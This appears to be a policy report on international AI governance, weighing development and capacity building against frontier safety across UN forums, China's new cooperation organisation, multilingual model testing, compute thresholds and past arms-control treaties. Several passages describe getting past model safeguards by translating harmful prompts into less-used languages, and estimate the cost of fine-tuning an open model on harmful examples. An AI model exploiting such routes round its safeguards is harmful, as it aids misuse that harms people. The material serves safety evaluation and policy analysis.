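Inclusion explains more of the weakness of the New Delhi text, because 86 governments would struggle to agree on a sharp one, particularly when they include both the United States and China. But the United States had refused to sign in Paris and, given its opposition to international control of AI, would probably have refused a strong text in New Delhi whatever the other 85 governments wanted. Final declarations don't show who asked for which change. Earlier drafts might show whether a developing country gave up a safety commitment in exchange for computing power. Without that evidence, changes of government and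 commercial rivalry explain the loss of safety commitments between Seoul and Paris better than the arrival of poorer countries does.

### Two resolutions and a compact

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the first, in March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. That resolution encouraged governments to make sure developers test systems for risks before deploying them, and called on states not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law. It also asked for help for developing countries. China led the second, in July, on capacity building. This resolution called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase that obviously bears on American chip export controls.

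Neither resolution contained a commitment specific to frontier AI, but the forum had never had one, so the test can't count this as a loss. The American text also covered development at length, although the US government at the time was strongly committed to work on frontier safety. The government wanted support from well over a hundred countries, and it could get that only with a text that offered them something.

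In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. They agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and asked for options for voluntary funding of AI capacity. Resolution 79/325 settled the details in August 2025 and gave the Dialogue seven topics. According to the United Nations, the organisers grouped these into four themes.

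| Theme | Topics from the resolution |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps, including high-performance computing; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The development of such systems; compatibility between countries' approaches |
| Human rights | Protection of rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

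Safety shared one of the seven themes with compatibility between national rules, which matters to any company that sells in several markets. That theme had the same rank as the AI divide. None of the seven is specifically about frontier models or catastrophic harm, although a delegate could raise either under safety or human oversight.

### What 1,500 submissions wanted

In six months of consultations before the meeting, only governments put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. Governments, companies, academics, engineers and civil society took part, and the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to a UN statement carried by IT-Online. More than 500 submissions, about a third, asked for the process to continue after July.

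This is probably the best evidence for how safety gets diluted. Only governments vote on resolutions, and safety is not their first choice. When a draft passes from experts to diplomats, it is likely to gain paragraphs on computing power and lose some on testing.

The figures don't show how strong the preference is. A government that wanted capacity slightly more than safety would give the same ranking as one that didn't care about safety at all. The respondents also chose to take part, so their answers are not a representative sample of world opinion. The governments would have had the same priorities in a forum that dealt only with safety. Some might have stayed away, which would have kept the text precise but left fewer countries bound by it.

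### Geneva, July 2026

The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Safety was prominent at the start. The co-chairs of the Dialogue and the Panel had talked about universal guardrails in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). In his speech, António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. In the session on safe AI the next day, co-chair Rebecca Finlay recalled that Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, according to the United Nations transcript.

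The governments stressed different priorities. The EU's representative wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who emphasized adoption and economic growth.

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue. In their summary, the two co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

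- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries benefit, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children from AI in particular, must be considered throughout an AI system's life.
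- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

None of these four areas is devoted to frontier risks. The first mentions "risks" in general, and the only harm any of them names is harm to children. They omit loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks, testing before release, incident reporting and the baselines Guterres asked for. The paragraph on divides, by contrast, details what countries lack. The agreed ground on safety had narrowed since the American-led resolution of 2024, which covered testing before deployment.

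The comparison is a little unfair, because diplomats negotiated the resolution line by line, while the co-chairs only recorded where they saw agreement. Speakers could have discussed frontier risks for hours without the co-chairs finding convergence on them. From the absence we can conclude that governments either did not agree on frontier risks or did not care enough to make their agreement noticeable, but not that they refused to talk about them.

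Civil society groups had wanted much more. Five coalitions asked for the summary to make precaution the starting point for developing and deploying AI, and to name uses that governments should ban or suspend. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) lists these uses, which range from mass biometric surveillance to systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Many of these groups speak for people in developing countries. They asked for capacity, environmental protection and bans on the most dangerous uses in the same document, and did not treat these as competing demands.

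Development gained rather little in Geneva, which suggests that it did not crowd out safety there. UN agencies added a section to their AI Resource Hub, an online directory, that lists capacity programmes and fellowships. The agencies had counted 623 capacity initiatives across 66 UN bodies, of which only 87 involved more than one body. A UNESCO official explained in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* that the portfolio was weighted towards tools and research, with comparatively little training. A directory can help a ministry find a course, but it does not fund a data centre or a cybercrime unit. Governments ranked capacity first but committed no new money to it in their areas of convergence.

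The Geneva forum produced general support for both subjects but few obligations on either. This points to a weakness of the forum itself, which meets for two days, works by broad agreement and cannot bind the countries that matter most. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) takes a similar view of the forum's powers and suggests that smaller coalitions work on shared problems and connect their results through the UN.

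One proposal of this kind came from Costa Rica, which has no frontier developer. It suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk classes, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in several languages. The proposal sets a date and describes work that someone could check, so it would meet the definition of a specific commitment if governments adopted it. It would also spare firms in developing countries repeated audits, but it would not limit what a frontier laboratory may build.

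### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Geneva meeting, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. The founders included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua.

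The agreement mentions safety in its statement of purpose. The organisation is to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its planned work is mostly about development. Xinhua listed three areas in July:

- capacity building, as the priority, through training, joint research and technical cooperation
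- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and building open-source projects together
- support for the UN and for a fair system of global governance

Xinhua added that membership would not put "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. That wording allows for necessary constraints, but it would reassure a government worried about safety rules.

Other descriptions give safety a larger role. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a body of communications agencies in former Soviet states, lists safe and ethical AI among the organisation's objectives and common technical standards among its functions. According to China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute expects the organisation to coordinate rules on classifying the risks of large models and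 joint responses to deepfakes and cross-border AI attacks. The institute also thinks that China and the United States could still cooperate on the risk from models that help people make biological weapons. These are the institute's hopes, and none is among the three areas that Xinhua announced.

China's earlier statements put more weight on safety. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which China (2025) submitted again to a UN commission, gives development and security equal importance. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) lists safety, reliability, controllability and fairness as its aims. The new organisation's stated direction does not mention controllability, the aim most relevant to escaped AI. One missing word proves little, but the list of planned work leaves out controllability too.

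China proposed the organisation in 2025 and set its priorities before looking for members, so this was not dilution by developing countries. An organisation that needs signatures has good reason to offer training and cheap technology, and to keep obligations to a minimum. The American alternative does much the same. At a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and minerals, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica that month and the Chinese organisation in July. As long as the two powers compete for members, a country that wants access to AI has little reason to accept safety duties from either.

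Participants at a Brookings-hosted dialogue, summarized by Tanner and colleagues, called the organisation "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African members, a claim that was already questionable in July. By the end of that month, 13 of the 37 signatories were African. The criticism about commitments is stronger. Some of the same participants thought China had built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy. If so, developing countries are mostly using the part of China's offer that has the fewest safeguards.

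### Why the Scientific Panel could cover both

The Scientific Panel is the main counterexample to the claim that a wider agenda dilutes work on safety. Its preliminary report covers both the AI divide and catastrophic harm, and it warns that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lag behind.

Universal membership even helped to put those risks before the UN. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved the Panel's members in February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, over strong American objections. A body limited to the frontier powers would have given the United States a veto. After Geneva, participants in the Brookings dialogue observed that the UN report had extended the organization's account of AI beyond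 capacity building to safety and security. Some of this came from Bletchley, the first summit, which commissioned the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Participants saw much the same risks in both reports. The UN, with its broader agenda, had taken up safety work that later summits neglected.

But the Panel has an easier task than diplomats do. Its members don't need a government's permission to describe a danger, and they can publish a disagreement instead of deleting the disputed sentence. The co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. Governments could have fought over a proposal to limit training runs, or to impose a levy on frontier developers to pay for computing power in Africa. The Panel shows that experts can study both subjects together without neglecting either one, but it is much weaker evidence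 that governments can negotiate binding promises on both. The Geneva summary, written after the co-chairs had heard the same experts, suggests how much can be lost between expert study and negotiation.

The structure of an agreement could reduce that loss. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a single framework with annexes that governments would negotiate. One part would set up a common way to evaluate frontier models, and another would link governance to fair access. If testing had its own annex, a weak deal on computing power would not have to weaken the tests. A government that opposed the tests would also have to reject that annex openly, whereas in Geneva the frontier baselines dropped out without any government having to reject them.

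## Which kinds of capacity building lower risk and which raise it

The co-chairs in Geneva wanted governments to close gaps ranging from connectivity to computing power, but closing different gaps would have very different effects on risk. Training a fraud investigator makes a country safer in almost any circumstances, whereas the effect of a large data centre depends on who rents it, which could be the country's hospitals, its secret police or a foreign AI developer.

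### Five kinds of help

| Kind | Use for development | Use for safety | How it could add risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity and skills | Access to schooling, payments and advice | People who can recognise fraud and install updates | More people and systems for attackers to reach | Tonga's expansion of 5G |
| Regulators and incident response | Trust in digital services | Warnings, investigation and recovery | Governments can turn the same powers on their critics | Joint training for Operation Serengeti 2.0 |
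| Model testing | Learning whether a tool works in local languages | Finding failures that developers missed | Published weaknesses can guide attackers | The safety institutes' multilingual tests |
| Computing power | Cheaper local services and research | Running tests; backup for essential services | Surveillance; a new frontier developer | Nvidia and Cassava's 12,000 processors in Africa |
| Open-weight models | Low cost and local adaptation | Inspection without the developer's permission | Anyone can remove the safeguards | Google's Gemma 2 |

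Aid plans usually include both connectivity and skills, but connectivity raises risk by exposing new users to fraud, while skills lower it by helping them avoid fraud. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) reports that about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are still offline, and that fewer than one in five rural residents there can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. Many of the people who go online next will probably have had little practice at spotting scams. Karim's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) reports that Tonga, besides expanding 5G, carried out a "Digital Readiness Assessment" of the risks as well as the gains, which was a sensible precaution.

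Whether helping regulators lowers or raises risk depends on the government. Segun and colleagues describe how Nigeria's government asked Twitter in 2022 for access that would let officials delete posts they considered inappropriate or hostile to the government. An official who can order a platform to remove a fraudulent advertisement can often also order it to remove posts about a protest. Donors can reduce this danger by funding courts that review such orders and by asking regulators to publish the orders.

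### Testing in local languages

The two aims overlap most in local testing. The United Nations Panel found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in less-used languages, which matters both to a health ministry choosing a chatbot and to a developer trying to prevent misuse.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a joint test by members of the international network of safety institutes. Singapore led the test, and Kenya was the only African participant. The testers wrote about 700 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards). They translated the prompts, in some cases only partly, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and gave them to two open-weight models,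 Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. An AI judge graded the answers, people who knew each language checked them, and the human verdict was final.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Japanese and Mandarin also trailed English, so the problem extends to languages with plenty of written material. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best non-English language, by about 8% and 14%.

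The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili within a single category of harm. A Kenyan ministry could use that result when deciding which model to buy, even if it had no interest in frontier risks.

The test had clear weaknesses. Its results come from one run per language, and few people checked each one. Translation also changed what some prompts tested. The Canadian team, which checked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer described a violation, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

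In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a later test of two AI agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in each of nine languages, this time including Hindi. The agents had simulated tools for jobs such as sending messages and moving money. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which included phishing and impersonation. The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger agent, and no language was consistently safer across all kinds of task.

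These pass rates do not measure how often the agents did harm, because an agent could also fail by refusing or bungling a harmless task. Around 30% of the harmless tasks in English went wrong in execution. But the results do limit the Panel's finding, since the evidence for weaker safeguards outside English is fairly strong for chatbots and much weaker for agents.

A smaller and more recent experiment found a sharper difference. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Bengali, Hindi, Swahili, Tagalog and Yoruba. If the true rate in English were also 9.3%, 75 requests would produce no unsafe answers less than once in a thousand tries. The grading is the weak point, because another model labelled the answers and no Yoruba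 speaker checked those in Yoruba.

In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards as much as 79% of the time by translating harmful English prompts into less-used languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The gap between English and these languages has probably narrowed since then. A later experiment found a rate of 9%, but it used different models and scoring, so the fall from 79% exaggerates the progress.

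### Why a weakness in Yoruba matters in London

An attacker can exploit a model's weaker safeguards in Yoruba without speaking the language, because translation software is free. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English and 90% in Yoruba. A well-informed attacker in London will use Yoruba, so raising the English figure to 99.9% does nothing to stop them. The risk of misuse of a global model therefore depends on the language in which its safeguards are weakest, even when every user lives in a rich country.

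The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) is a guide from the frontier developers' industry body to testing models in several languages for the gravest kinds of misuse, including help with biological and chemical weapons. It warns that mixing languages or changing the script can also weaken safeguards. Frontier developers therefore have a self-interested reason to pay testers in cities such as Lagos.

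AI judges are not yet good enough to automate the work. In the chatbot test, the AI judge and the human checkers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 15% in Telugu and almost 19% in Japanese. A common mistake by the AI judge was to approve an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help. With agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the judge and the language, and was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Good testing therefore needs people who speak the language well, and for many languages most of those people live in excluded countries.

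Test results can also help attackers. If testers publish prompts that get past a model's safeguards in Swahili, attackers can use them until the developer fixes the fault. Testers can send the most dangerous findings to the developer first and publish only the overall scores. They should also keep some prompts private because a developer may train a model on published ones, and the model then passes the test without becoming any safer.

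### An African safety institute

Segun and colleagues want an African AI safety institute and test sets in more than 25 African languages. The chatbot test gives a rough idea of the work. With 700 prompts in each of 25 languages, the institute would need 17,500 translations, and two models would produce 35,000 answers. If one person can translate and check ten prompts an hour, or grade 20 answers, the translation and the grading would each take 1,750 hours, or about two working years in total. A staff of a dozen could repeat the grading several times a year as new models came out. Testing agents would take longer because the staff would also have to translate the software tools the agents use.

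Covering twenty-five languages would leave out most of those spoken on the continent, but covering many more may not be practical yet. The Panel cites an estimate that just over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI.

A regional institute makes sense because languages cross borders, and Kenya and Tanzania would otherwise both pay for the same tests in Swahili. Its staff could test open-weight models without permission, as the network did, but they would need an agreement with the developer to examine a closed model in any depth.

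The institute would find authority harder to obtain than staff. A group of African governments might give its findings some force by agreeing not to buy models that failed its tests, a threat that a small country could hardly make alone.

The institute would also need some independence from those governments. If they appointed its director each year, the staff might hesitate to test a surveillance system that one of the governments had just bought.

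### Readiness and the order of steps

A country that cannot afford to build everything has to decide what to build first. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes assessing each country's readiness and using the results to set priorities in phases. Its own assessment rates 24 countries on 22 indicators, based on public information up to the end of August 2026.

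| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries where it is relatively stable |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

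Most of the 24 governments in the sample can write a standard, but far fewer can test a model or restrict its use. Thirteen of the countries are rich, so these gaps are not unique to developing countries.

The assessment is an unreliable guide to the poorest countries. Only three of the 24 countries are in the lower-middle or low income groups (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), and their combined result on technical safety rests on twelve scores, four from each country. India's circumstances have little in common with Ethiopia's. The assessment also relies on public documents, which favours governments that publish a lot.

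For this group, the World Internet Conference suggests beginning with institutions, international participation and shared knowledge. Testing is among the group's weakest areas, and if countries followed this order strictly, it might come years after their hospitals had started using AI. UNDP's plan has the same problem. It recommends basic connectivity and offline tools for the least capable countries, privacy and governance frameworks for those in the middle, and leadership on standards and safety for the most capable. But a triage tool on a basic phone can give dangerous advice in a country with almost no regulators. That country could borrow testers from a regional institute before it has its own.

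### Computing power for an advice line and for a frontier model

Computing power is harder to judge, because the same chips can run a health service or train a dangerous model. But these two uses need very different amounts of it.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a national health advice line uses a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the Gemma 2 model in the institutes' test, and handles a million 1,000-token conversations a day. The service would need 2 × 27 billion × 1 billion, or 5.4 × 10¹⁹, operations a day. If an advanced chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second on this work, six or seven chips would handle the average load, and 20 would cover busy hours and breakdowns.

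The same 20 chips could support a testing institute. The network's members tested agents' hacking skills by giving them ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tests therefore used at most about 3 billion tokens, which a model of this size could process on the 20 chips in less than a day.

Stauffacher's proposed threshold for binding rules, 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, is a convenient marker for the computation needed to train a frontier model. A chip is assumed here to perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, where it can work more efficiently than when running a trained model.

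| Chips | Comparable to | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The advice line | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | The size above which Trager and colleagues suggest a licence | 8 years | 79 years |
| 12,000 | Nvidia and Cassava's African project, if all in one place | 8 months | 6½ years |
| 100,000 | A very large single cluster | 29 days | 9½ months |

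A country could run 50 such advice lines before it reached 1,000 chips. Donors can therefore pay for local services and testing with almost no chance of creating a new frontier developer. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the United Nations Panel's November brief also found that countries have several routes to AI capacity besides building frontier models, and that tools for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits.

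The 12,000 processors are a borderline case. If they were all in one place and dedicated to one task, they could reach the bottom of the range within a year. But Nvidia and Cassava plan to spread them over five countries, and most of the computing time will presumably go to paying customers. A regional pool of that size would still be large enough to justify a rule on who may rent a big share of it and for how long, because each additional frontier developer is one more that has to hold back when a model looks too dangerous to release.

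Limiting chips does little to prevent other harms. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so retraining the same 27-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of harmful examples would take 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or little more than an hour of one chip's work, though the model might need several chips to fit in memory. Facial recognition does not require a frontier cluster either, and Ugandan police were using it by 2020. Citizens need courts and privacy laws to protect them from surveillance, whatever the size of the data centre.

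UNDP warns that countries with fragile power systems that run on fossil fuels could end up hosting energy-intensive "data farms" for the rest of the world, suffering the environmental harm and keeping little of the value. It suggests instead that neighbouring countries treat computing power, data and basic models as regional public goods, for example through a shared research cloud for Southeast Asia.

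### Open-weight models as aid

Open-weight models give a country much of the independence it wants. Sensitive data can stay within its borders, local engineers can adapt the model, and the developer cannot switch it off. But the developer also cannot see who is using the model or stop them.

Segun and colleagues describe a report in which OpenAI said it had found accounts using ChatGPT to write comments and articles aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. A self-described youth organisation was posting the comments on its own social media pages. OpenAI banned the accounts, which it could do because the text came from its own servers, where its staff could see the pattern. If the organisation had run an open-weight model on a rented machine, no developer would have noticed, and someone in Ghana would have had to detect the campaign from the posts themselves.

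Faults are also harder to repair in open-weight models. When testers find a fault in a closed model, the developer can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but copies of the old one stay in circulation, and attackers can keep using them.

But open weights make independent testing much easier. Some of the most promising testing methods look for signs of deception inside a model. The Panel notes that outside testers can apply these methods to a closed model only if the developer gives them deep access. With an open-weight model, a university in Nairobi could do this work without a contract with the developer.

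The risk from an open-weight model depends mostly on what it can do. A small model that answers questions about maize diseases gives a criminal little help beyond what a search engine already provides. The World Internet Conference recommends releasing open models in phases according to their capabilities and potential for misuse, and keeping records of who passes them on. Such records would be hard to keep once anyone could copy the files, so the decision about the first release matters most.

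Donors can follow the same principle by supporting models just good enough for each service. They would have to reconsider from time to time, because "small" models keep getting more capable.

### The American rule on rented chips

Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad, so they did not need to import any.

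The rule may delay some frontier models. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models, so a delay would give defenders everywhere more time to prepare. Developing countries would also wait longer for better free models.

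The effect on countries that host the data centres could be good or bad. Suppose an operator sells 60% of its capacity to Chinese customers and 40% to local ones, and just covers its costs. If it loses the Chinese customers and can't replace them, it has to earn two and a half times as much from each hour of computing it still sells to cover its costs. It will probably not build a second centre. But it has already paid for its chips, so it may rent the idle ones cheaply to local universities and start-ups for a while. A government could use that period to get more computing power for its own people.

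The rule also weakens the argument that a country gains autonomy by hosting data centres. The US government now has a say over whom such a centre can serve, even if local staff run it. The country depends less on a foreign cloud company but just as much on the supplier of the chips. For the essential services that most need protection from a cut-off, a small reserve of chips already paid for and installed would be more dependable than a large centre that needs new licences and deliveries.

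### The fund and the network

António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI to help pay for capacity in developing countries. In July 2026, when the fund was still a proposal, the Panel mentioned it as one way to pool money from governments and other contributors.

The UN-backed Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building is further along. Saudi Arabia and Kenya gave it early momentum with a joint call at the General Assembly. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that fourteen countries had nominated institutions by the time of a session at the 2026 summit in India. Six are African (Kenya, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Senegal, Guinea and South Africa) and five are Asian (China, India, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia). The others are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. In July, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China,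 had agreed to contribute, according to Karim. The number of contributors does not indicate how large the budget is or how much of it will go to safety.

Of those fourteen countries, only Kenya has its own seat in the network of safety institutes, while Slovakia takes part through the European Union. This suggests that the governments organising capacity building are mostly not the ones developing safety tests. Kenya's institutions could pass methods from one network to the other, but that is a lot of work for one country.

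In April 2026 the Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, asked the UN Dialogue to build on the proposed fund and to support mechanisms for tracking the money. It also objected to a narrow focus on "AI safety" and wanted more attention to existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers who label data. The objection matters for how donors define safety spending. A budget that counted only tests for biological weapons would leave out mobile-money fraud, but if every privacy course counted, a donor could report high safety spending without testing any models.

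### Would a shared budget crowd out either aim?

Safety work costs little compared with computing power, so it should be easy to afford, but it is also easy to cut when other costs rise. Suppose a regional programme has $100 million for two years. It spends $80 million on 2,000 chips with their building and power supply, $17 million on training and grants, and $3 million on a testing team of 30 people who each cost $50,000 a year. If the chips cost 5% more than planned, the programme is short by $4 million, more than the whole testing budget. A manager who has already laid the building's foundations will find it simpler to postpone the tests than to buy 100 fewer chips.

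Conversely, requiring too much spending on safety can harm development. If donors insisted on spending 30% of the programme's budget on safety, the testing team would get ten times what it had planned to spend. Taking the extra $27 million from the computing budget would cut the number of chips by a third. The team probably could not hire enough qualified people in two years to use the money, which might go on conferences instead.

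The programme can avoid both problems more easily if it protects specific posts and tasks instead of a percentage. It could promise, for instance, to keep 30 testers employed for five years and to test every health tool in its users' languages. The computing budget could then rise or fall without affecting either commitment.

The UN's own list of capacity initiatives includes many tools and comparatively little training, so spending on people probably needs this protection most. Equipment is quicker to buy and easier to publicize, whereas a regulator takes years to train and may then leave for a better-paid job at a bank.

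### The lesson of One Laptop per Child

UNDP cites One Laptop per Child, which supplied computers to schoolchildren in developing countries, as a warning about AI. The laptops often arrived without trained teachers, good material in local languages or a reliable internet connection, and many ended up unused or misused.

A country could repeat this mistake with safety equipment. It could buy a cluster for testing models but have nobody who knows how to design a test. Or a team could find a serious fault but have no contact at the developer and no power to stop the ministry from using the model. Either way, the country would be no safer. An unused cluster might even add to the danger if its managers rented it out to cover the electricity bill without asking what the tenant was doing.

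Two successful projects had the institutions that the laptops lacked. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, according to the Panel, and it saved thousands from preventable blindness because an existing care network gave them follow-up treatment. In Kiribati, AI monitoring helped recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing because the software could identify suspicious boats and the authorities could impose and collect the fines.

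Amandeep Singh Gill observed in a United Nations statement that AI's benefits "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". A donor who wants quick results will therefore favour countries that already have hospitals, regulators and engineers, and the divide between them and the poorest countries will grow. The least prepared countries need longer commitments with less to show in the first years. The World Internet Conference suggests judging capacity programmes by whether people use, maintain and update the tools. A donor to a testing institute could ask how many faults its staff reported in the previous year and how many of those the developers had fixed.

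## Whether aid tied to restraint has worked: nuclear, ozone and pandemic treaties

It is harder for a donor to tell whether money persuades a government to give something up than to count the faults a testing institute reports. No AI agreement has yet paid countries for restraint, so the evidence has to come from older treaties. Three of them set up an exchange between richer and poorer countries, with very different results.

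| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone layer | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Montreal Protocol of 1987, with a fund added in 1990 | WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025 |
| What poorer countries give | A promise not to build nuclear weapons | An end to certain chemicals | Samples and genetic data from dangerous germs |
| What they get | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | The extra cost of changing over | A share of vaccines, tests and medicines |
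| Who pays | Supplier governments, largely by choice | Rich countries, on a fixed scale | Manufacturers, under contracts not yet agreed |
| Who checks | International inspectors | Governments' own reports, and scientists who measure the air | Not settled |

### Nuclear aid and the promise not to build a bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Its other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, members that can do so are to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

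The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and also inspects them to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, argues that the agency's goals conflict, that it isn't clear which should take priority, and that this has sometimes slowed its adoption of better inspection methods. A combined AI agency could have the same problem, because an official who hopes to open a computing centre in a country has a reason to avoid inspections that might upset its government.

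Nuclear inspectors at least have a physical material to measure. The IAEA's yardsticks are 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. But small measurement errors matter at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 0.5%, 40 kilograms, five times the IAEA's yardstick, could disappear within the margin of error.

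The United States is the largest contributor to the IAEA's aid programme. An American official said in a 2018 speech, published by the New Paradigms Forum, that the country had given more than $374 million in voluntary contributions since 2010. But much nuclear aid goes directly from one government to another, and that aid has been only loosely tied to restraint. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds very little evidence that suppliers aimed to prevent proliferation. They mostly helped countries that were strategically useful to them.

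India is the clearest example of a country receiving much of what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers without promising to forgo nuclear weapons. It never joined the treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with India.

### Did civilian aid help to spread nuclear weapons?

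*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) uses the same collection of agreements to examine what happened to the recipients. Fuhrmann compared countries over several decades, allowing for other influences such as military threats. Those that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced a threat to their security. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann reasons that civilian aid makes a later weapons programme cheaper and gives leaders confidence that it will succeed.

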